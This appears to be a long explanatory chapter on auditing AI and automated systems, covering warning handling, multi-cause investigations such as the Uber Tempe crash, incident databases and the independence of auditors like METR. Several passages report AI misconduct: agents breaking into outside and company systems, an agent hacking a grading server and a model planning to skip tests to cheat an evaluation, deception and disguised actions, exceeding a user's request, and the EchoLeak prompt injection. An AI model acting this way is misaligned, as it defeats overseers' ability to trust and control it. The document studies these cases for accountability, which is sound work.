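In September, a warning from internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

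This decision is a better sign than OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' unease. But it is only one decision, and OpenAI made it while memories of the July break-in were fresh. The company also did not have to wait long for a replacement, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results, and whether it would have held to that standard if no replacement had been close.

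David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Robinson was in a good position to see how the company handled safety evidence, but one person's judgement of a culture is hard to check. OpenAI has an interest in defending itself, although it can point to the shelved model. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can stop a model that fails a formal test and still ignore concerns that no test covers. A complete record of past warnings and what happened after each would be better evidence than either statement.

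### Following a warning to a decision

The auditor can begin such a record by choosing one warning and tracing it from the first report to the final decision. In the city, the result might look like this:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claimant phones to say that the pay record is wrong |
| 1 | A caseworker releases the payment and makes a note of the error |
| 12 | A team leader notices the same error in nine other claims and emails the data team |
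| 40 | An engineer reads the email and contacts the pay-data company |
| 75 | The benefits manager hears about the error from a journalist |

The caseworker and the team leader acted reasonably, but the only person who could pause the tool did not learn of the fault for 75 days. The trace also shows two gaps that could be fixed. The email had no deadline, and the engineer had no duty to tell the manager.

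Each handover is a chance to lose the warning. If a warning has to pass through five people, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the chance that it arrives is:

0.8⁵ = 33%

Suppose staff can also report directly to someone with authority, and this works half the time. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.67 × 0.5) = 66%

A direct route that works only half the time therefore doubles the chance.

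Some concerns never become warnings. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had to help build software to track garment workers, and noticed from the videos that the workers worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team disliked the project and gave it a low priority until the client went away. The company had no record of the objection, so another team could have accepted the same client. The auditor should therefore ask which projects ended without a recorded reason, and why.

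An audit of how an organisation handled warnings is unfair if it traces only the warnings that came true. Suppose staff raise 200 concerns a year and four of them come before serious failures. Stopping work for two days over each concern would take 400 days, so managers have to set most of them aside, and some of those decisions will look terrible in hindsight. The auditor should draw a random sample of concerns, including false alarms, and judge each decision by what people knew at the time. A fair standard is whether somebody made a quick check in proportion to the possible harm and wrote down the reason for continuing.

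The auditor should ask for a list of every launch in the past year, with the objections to each, any delays and the name of anybody who overruled an objection. If a company had 40 launches, 15 objections and no delays, objections probably have little effect on its decisions. If nobody objected to any of the 40 launches, people may be afraid to object.

In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, large technology companies use an error budget to agree in advance when to stop releasing new features. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to justify doing so in a written review. The city could adopt a similar rule and stop holding payments for the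 rest of the month once 20 eligible households have gone unpaid past their rent day.

Kroll and colleagues caution that error budgets work partly because downtime also hurts the company. A company has less reason to keep to its error budget when outsiders bear the harm, and Kroll and colleagues think regulation or other outside pressure has to enforce it in those cases.

Staff also need a way to report problems without risking their careers. Aviation and medicine have protected reporting systems, which shield the person who reports and oblige the organisation to respond. The auditor should check whether contractors can use the organisation's reporting system, whether reports can bypass the reporter's manager, and what happened to the careers of people who made reports.

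An auditor can check whether the reporting system works by taking the last 20 confirmed faults and finding out whether anybody knew about each one beforehand. If people knew about 12 of them but reported only three, the system is missing three quarters of the warnings it could have received. This is a better test than counting reports, which is a poor measure because a low number can mean that there are few problems or that people are afraid to report them.

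Appointing an official critic is a weaker remedy. According to Kroll and colleagues, experiments find that assigning someone to play devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the group knows the dissent is only a role. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An auditor can look for a decision that changed because of the critic.

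### Whether some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for anybody to step in. Small faults in them will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

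Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, is more encouraging. Kroll and colleagues report that these organisations can sometimes stay safe even with unreliable equipment. They treat small irregularities as information about the whole system and value maintenance as much as new technology. Everyone is responsible for noticing danger, but it is clear who makes each decision. They also investigate failures to improve the system, not to find a culprit.

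Neither position is easy to test. A long safe period does not refute Perrow, who can answer that the accident has not happened yet. The other researchers chose organisations with good records, so we can't tell from their work how many organisations had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. Aircraft carriers also do much the same work year after year, while an AI company may change its product every week.

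Perrow is right that adding checks can backfire. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of errors. Two reviewers who work independently and just as carefully would together miss 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they will miss 16%, more than one careful reviewer would.

Some machine learning failures fit Perrow's theory well. When Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround in 2025, they exposed a separate fault that the workaround had hidden, and nobody had a warning to pass on. Challenger was different because engineers had seen the danger and said so. The signals that OpenAI had in May and June also make it hard to call the July break-in unforeseeable. Kroll and colleagues think that most famous disasters involved hazards that people knew about but did not act on. Better ownership, incentives and reporting could prevent such failures, so a company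 should not use Perrow's theory to excuse ignoring a warning.

Perrow's theory suggests making the system simpler and less tightly coupled to deal with faults that nobody foresees. Leveson, whose position Kroll and colleagues follow, thinks extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against that model. Redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot arise is better still, and reduces both risk and complexity.

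The city's tool holds a payment as soon as it flags a claim, so one bad batch of pay data can stop thousands of payments overnight. The city could instead keep paying while caseworkers review the flagged claims, and recover money paid on claims that turn out to break the rules. It would lose some money, because not everybody could repay. But a fault in the tool, even one nobody had imagined, would then usually create extra work for caseworkers instead of leaving a family without rent money.

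## Investigating a failure and finding which layers caused it

After a system has caused harm, the people in charge of each layer have reason to look for the cause in somebody else's. The investigator needs a way to test their explanations against one another. Suppose that in one month 120 eligible households in the city go unpaid past their rent day, when the usual number is two. The investigator could work in this order:

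1. Release the payments, then save the evidence before anyone repairs the software. That means switching off automatic deletion and copying the logs, the pay records as the tool received them, and the exact versions of the model, settings and import program.
2. Build a timeline from several independent records, including what each person could see at the time.
3. Write down rival explanations and what each one predicts. If bad pay data caused the missed payments, most of the households should work for a few employers. If slow reviews caused them, the households should work for many employers, and their claims should have waited unusually long.
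4. Replay the month using the stored data. The first run should change nothing, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is missing something. Later runs change one layer at a time, then several together.
5. Sort the findings into the trigger, the contributing causes and the missing safeguards.

The trigger is the event that set off the harm, in this case the pay-data company's switch from monthly to weekly totals for some employers. A contributing cause made the trigger more harmful, as a two-week queue for reviews would. A missing safeguard is a check that would have stopped the harm, such as an alarm when an employer's reported pay falls by 77% overnight. Fixing the trigger prevents a repeat of the same accident, while adding the alarm could also catch faults nobody has thought of.

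### Why one root cause is often the wrong answer

Many organisations end an investigation by naming a single root cause. Suppose the city's replays give these numbers of unpaid households:

| | Prompt reviews | Two-week queue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pay data | 2 | 10 |
| Weekly totals read as monthly | 5 | 120 |

Serious harm requires both incorrect data and slow reviews. Few payments are wrongly held when the data is correct, and caseworkers who review cases promptly release most wrongly held payments before the rent is due.

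Testing one fault at a time is misleading here, and the result depends on the starting point. If engineers start from the healthy system and add one fault, they see three or eight extra unpaid households, depending on the fault, and may dismiss both faults. OpenAI's separate tests of the changes behind its flattering ChatGPT update had this weakness. If investigators start from the failure and repair one fault, correcting the data prevents 110 of the 118 extra cases and clearing the queue prevents 115. Each team can say that the other caused more than 90% of the harm. The two shares add up to 191%, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each fault caused.

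The opposite problem arises when either fault is enough by itself to cause the failure. If bad pay data and a wrong bank account number would each have stopped a payment, repairing only one leaves the payment stopped, so investigators who test one repair at a time will wrongly conclude that neither fault was a cause.

The remedy is to test combinations of suspected faults, but each additional fault doubles the number of runs. Testing every combination takes 16 runs for four faults and 1,024 for ten. The investigator can keep the number down by starting with pairs that the control diagram connects, such as the pay data and the review queue.

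Sometimes there is no fault to repair. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel that treats accidents as ordinary variations that happen to combine. For example, a plausible but wrong output from an AI system can pass through review, publication and a final decision while each step works as designed.

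### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's logs and cameras:

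| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
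| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; begins a one-second wait | Looking down, then up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the wait, sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
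| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her past positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for somebody it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The wrong labels were recognition failures, but discarding her history was a design choice, and a better design could have made those labels much less dangerous.

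Investigators also used logs to check the operator's account. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input, and records from a video service showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. Video from the car made the road look very dark, but four nights later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Uber never gave the operator the drug test that its own policy required after a crash, so that evidence is missing. A police specialist who examined her at the scene had found no grounds for testing.

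### Three rules about braking

Uber had made the software wait one second before emergency braking because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The software would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact. It also limited the braking force and how fast that force could build up.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these rules interacted. Removing only the wait would have brought forward the alarm and a gradual slowdown. Removing only the ban on braking to reduce the impact would have left 0.2 seconds to brake, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at nearly 39 mph. With both rules gone, the car would have had about 22 metres in which to slow from 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At the maximum braking that Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared:

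impact speed = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

That assumes full braking from the first instant. The limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept the impact speed at 30 mph or more. An engineer who removed one rule at a time would therefore have concluded that none of them mattered much.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

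### Replaying the crash

Investigators had three ways to ask what would have happened if one part of the system had been different:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking left on | In simulation, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber's software from six months later | In simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her |
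| An attentive operator | The car would have stopped in time if she had braked hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site |

Each result needs some caution. Volvo ran its own simulation and assumed perfect sensors. Its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds of up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car when the brakes would have come on. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model of car either avoided a moving dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it, which supports Volvo's result. Uber's simulation changed several rules at once, so it shows that the new software was better but not which change mattered. The third result is a calculation about an ideal driver.

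Even so, any one of these changes would probably have saved Herzberg's life. For prevention, all three failures count as causes, and naming one as the root cause would hide the others.

### The company and the state

Before the crash, Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks and that some operators broke its ban on phones. It had used motorised dummies to train operators to expect such crossings, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet the software had no adequate way to predict such a crossing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban. It had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The operator in the crash spent 34% of her driving time that night looking down. If she had done the same on earlier trips, a supervisor could have noticed it on the video.

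About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in that field. Arizona did not ask for a safety plan as long as somebody sat in the car, and the federal government only invited companies to submit one.

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. This ranking is open to question, because NTSB wrote in the same report that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they watch a system less closely the better it works. Uber had relied on a safeguard that it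 should have expected to fail. The six recommendations fit that reading better than they fit the ranking, since they were addressed to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle departments, and none to drivers. Auditors should compare the stated cause in an accident report with the recommended repairs.

### What investigators need when an agent fails

A car's position and speed are easy to record. An AI agent may read an email, search the web and run a program before it does any harm, and its developer may keep only part of the record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that sorts the causes into three groups:

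| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information that the agent finds |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out |

"Cognitive" here describes what the agent visibly did, without assuming that it has a mind like a person's. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the last step before the harm.

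They apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The scaffolding's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. But the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and obeyed anyway. A developer might fix the first error by marking more clearly where each piece of text came from, while the second would probably need a change in training.

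To settle such questions, Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need:

- activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning
- system documentation, with the exact version, a log of changes, and settings such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), plus access to the system for replays
- tool information, such as each tool's version, the agent's permissions, any errors, and the tool's state before and after the agent used it

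Much of this is private, so they suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators. They cite Anthropic's default, as of 2025, of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days, and recommend a similar period that developers can extend for riskier uses. Thirty days may be too short for faults that develop slowly. Anthropic took at least that long to correct its misrouted requests in 2025, so records of the earliest cases could have expired before anyone knew to save them. A developer could keep a small random sample of records for much longer, with users' consent.

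The framework is a useful checklist, but nobody has yet shown that two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion. It acknowledges that its groups overlap. A badly chosen reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task. The framework advises putting each cause in the group that best helps someone find a repair.

### What incident databases can count

Public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the press. Popchanovska and colleagues analysed 9,705 entries from three of them: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used a language model to identify how companies, courts and others responded. It found a response in 6,902 entries, and the team classified 6,893 of those.

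The most common of the study's 32 types of response was an investigation into the incident, which appeared in about a third of the classified entries. Between 34% and 45% of entries, depending on the database, included at least one of two other types: action by courts or police, and action by regulators. Denial or avoidance appeared in only 3% to 4%. These figures are based on newspaper reports. An investigation counts even if the company only announced it, and journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent, so denial and avoidance are probably more common than these figures.

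The bias can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 failures lead to lawsuits and the other 900 to quiet repairs. If the press reports 80% of the lawsuits and 5% of the repairs, a database built from press reports will contain 80 lawsuits and 45 repairs. Failures that led to lawsuits will make up 64% of its entries but only 10% of all failures.

The study's design adds other distortions. It represents each entry by a single article, which for the AI Incident Database is the first report linked to the incident. It also does not remove duplicate entries for incidents that appear in more than one database, so it counts some incidents two or three times.

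Early articles are a poor source for causes because they usually appear before anyone has investigated. WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) came out 12 days before the NTSB ruled on the Tempe crash, and its headline mentions only the car's failure to recognise the pedestrian. A database entry based on that article could not include the ruling on Uber's management or Arizona's oversight.

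Broad categories lose information too. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Both might be recorded in a database as collisions with the same technical cause.

An auditor can still use these databases to add to a list of hazards, since one real case shows that a failure can happen. The databases can't show how often failures occur or what share begin outside the model. For that, somebody would need to investigate a random sample of failures, including those that never reached the press, and measure how much people used each system.

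### When an agent misbehaves on a flawed task

Suppose a developer accidentally gives an agent an impossible programming task, and the agent breaks into the server that grades its work and changes the score. People may blame the model's disposition (a tendency it learned in training), the task or the permissions. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, some of whose tasks were also unsolvable, raised the same question of what to blame.

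One argument for blaming the model's disposition is that an honest programmer would report that the task was impossible. A model that cheats on this task may also cheat on other difficult work, which is what people want agents for. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI model whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests.

There is also a good case for blaming the task. An agent that can earn a reward only by cheating faces pressure that most users would never create, so the incident may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. If the instructions did not forbid changing the server, the agent may have had to guess what its developer wanted.

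The case for blaming the permissions is that no model is perfectly reliable, so the developer should have kept the marking server out of reach. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to log in to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent went beyond his request and changed the computer's system, which left the computer unusable. It could do so only because it had the access and nobody was watching.

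A replay can test these explanations by running the same case many times with a different model, a corrected task or narrower permissions. An invented result might look like this, counting attempts to reach the marking server in 100 runs:

| | Possible task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 40 |
| Comparison model | 0 | 3 |

The disposition and the task both matter here, as the two faults did in the city. The task would be the better explanation if the comparison model had also made 40 attempts at the impossible task, and the original model's disposition would be the better explanation if that model had made 40 attempts at the possible one. Narrower permissions might stop attempts from succeeding without changing their number, so the investigator should count attempts and successes separately.

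The best comparison is the same model trained without the suspected reward, but that can be expensive, so an earlier version may have to do. Investigating rare behaviour takes many runs, about 300 if the agent misbehaves once in 100. The investigator also has to restore the tools and files to their original state, and the agent may behave differently if something reveals that the case is a replay. The investigator can look for possible explanations in the agent's written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

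Even a perfect replay shows only which changes would have prevented the harm. Who should have made them depends on who could have foreseen the danger and had the authority to act. The NTSB leaves fault and legal liability out of its investigations. The developer may still be responsible for a failure blamed on the model's disposition, because the developer's training produced it. If the failure is blamed on the model's permissions instead, the model may still be unsafe to use elsewhere.

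The developer should narrow the permissions first, because that helps whichever explanation is right and is faster than retraining. If the model also misbehaves on tasks that aren't flawed, the developer should retrain it before giving it to customers, because they will choose their own permissions.

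## Choosing the auditor and judging whether the audit can be trusted

An audit of the city's benefit tool could reach different conclusions depending on who carried it out. The benefits office's staff know where the old files are, but they answer to the manager who lowered the threshold. A consultancy doesn't report to that manager, but it may want next year's contract. Readers who see only the finished report have to judge how much these conflicts of interest affected it.

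### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Almost everything, at any stage | Weak, since the organisation pays and promotes the auditors | Knows the system well but may share its builders' assumptions | Whatever senior managers grant |
| Paid outside firm | What the contract allows | Partial, since the client can hire another firm next time | Varies; few firms can both test a model and examine an organisation | None beyond the contract |
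| Public auditor, such as a national audit office | Records that the law entitles it to see | Strong, since it does not need the agency's money or goodwill | Often better on management than on machine learning | Can demand evidence but usually can't order repairs |
| Independent investigator | Anything from public documents to full records | Strong if nobody under investigation pays or can end the work | Can bring in specialists for the case | The NTSB can issue subpoenas; researchers usually need an invitation |

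Access and independence tend to conflict, because organisations show the most to people they trust. The city could get some of both by using internal and outside auditors. The internal auditors would check the tool all year and report to the city council instead of the benefits manager. An outside auditor chosen by the council would then repeat a random sample of their tests. Repeating 20 tests costs much less than a second full audit, and if several results differ, the council knows not to rely on the rest.

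### An internal audit, stage by stage

The best-known plan for an internal audit comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies must keep records of how they made safety decisions. Their framework has five stages, all before release:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
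|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the product's purpose with the organisation's principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and who is affected, and interview them | Stakeholder map; interview records; a start on the FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's records and note what is missing | Audit checklist; model cards (what a model is for and how it performs); datasheets (where data came from) |
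| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate the risks | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan; design history file; summary report |

Managers then decide whether to release the product, and the auditors track the repairs. The design history file, an idea taken from medical device development, collects all the other documents so that a later investigator can see what the team knew and when. The city's file should contain the decision to hold payments automatically and any objections to it.

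The framework was an advance because most earlier audits came from outsiders testing products already on sale, when repairs were expensive and people might already have been harmed. But the framework leaves the release decision with the company and doesn't require it to publish anything. The paper illustrates the stages with invented products, so it doesn't show how the auditors would perform under a real launch deadline.

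Later events at Google showed how vulnerable internal critics can be. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led the company's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 during a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said she had been fired, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Neither case concerned a product audit, but both could discourage employees from reporting bad audit findings.

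Model cards became common across the industry. The stakeholder maps and design histories reveal more about the organisation, but where they existed, they mostly stayed private. In 2022 *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and three other researchers, argued that outside auditors need legal protection, guaranteed access and a body to accredit them.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has what those researchers wanted, at least within central government. The law entitles it to see ministries' records, and it chooses what to audit. In 2021 it published its audit criteria, which cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, general computer controls and ethics. In May 2022 it reported on nine algorithms that government bodies were using.

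Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults such as poor control over performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. The police, for example, were not checking for bias in software that predicted where crime would occur, a kind of system in which a feedback loop can go unnoticed. Some agencies had outsourced an algorithm without settling who was responsible for what.

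The audit shows that a public auditor can examine very different systems against one set of criteria, and that these criteria can catch faults outside the model. The Court picked the nine because they affected citizens or businesses, so we can't infer that two thirds of all government algorithms were faulty. The Court can't order an agency to repair anything. It reports to parliament, which has to press the minister. In its 2024 survey of central government, the Court counted 433 AI systems, and nobody had assessed the risks for more than half of them.

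### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to create a market for outside audits. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

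impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it does not have to test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

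In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers could not tell employers with no such tool from those ignoring the law.

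The reports that do appear may also be unusually favourable. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit of a hiring tool, and 80 get good results and 20 get bad ones. If 40% of those with good results publish them, but only 5% of those with bad results do, the public sees 32 good reports and one bad one. About 97% of the published audits would then be good, compared with 80% of all the audits.

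Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers, and people disagreed about who counted as an auditor.

The New York State Comptroller, a public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about such tools went to the wrong place, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many people had a grievance. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17, most of which the department had missed.

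### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to invite outside reviewers without a law that requires it. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk in 2026:

| Subject of the review | What METR could use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February report, on AI that automates research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
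| August report, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk was probably low, but the evidence was weak |
| August report, on AI that automates research | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

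The middle review, from October, shows why readers should check the reasons behind a reviewer's conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that harm from misalignment is unlikely because the company's models probably can't do much in secret, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement will therefore stop applying as the models improve, even if nothing else at the company changes.

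They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. That doubt matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and that the company's tests pass a safe model 95% of the time. What the reader should think after a pass depends on how often the tests would also pass a dangerous one:

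| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Reader's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.16) = 83% |
| 10% | 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.02) = 97% |

In the first row, passing the tests tells the reader almost nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they knew while writing that Anthropic could do either.

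The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

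Wider access brought a new difficulty, since an auditor may see evidence that it can't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check its reasoning themselves.

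Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts, and Claude read them. An auditor would want to plant known incidents among them and count how many Claude found.

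### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Staff also move between METR and AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic to join METR.

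METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in February and again in October, which gives some reason to doubt that these ties have made it timid. Very few people know how to assess such models, and many of those who do have worked at the companies that build them. A rule as strict as the accountants' might therefore exclude everyone competent to do the work. A practical compromise would be to bar reviewers from judging their own work or that of close friends and former managers, and to publish the remaining ties.

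Gyges's other complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. A contract guaranteeing access for three years would help, but a legal requirement would help more.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had tighter limits, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say that, apart from cases noted in the text, it removed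 nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the work focused on 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board the first group used, but did not pursue this because it happened after 13 July.

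The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week. It can't show why work continued after the warning signs in May and June, or whether OpenAI's repairs are adequate. An audit of the organisation would have to answer those questions, and a headline about independent experts investigating OpenAI could easily lead a reader to think the experts had answered them.

Time also limited the investigation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person 194 hours to review at ten seconds each. The investigators therefore relied heavily on software to sort them, and they say it was unreliable at telling some categories apart. The records were also not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Anyone who audits agents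 should compare their transcripts with logs that the agents cannot access.

### What the law requires and what a certificate covers

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the suppliers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 17 requires suppliers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk and incidents, and a clear division of responsibility. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which suppliers collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, suppliers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

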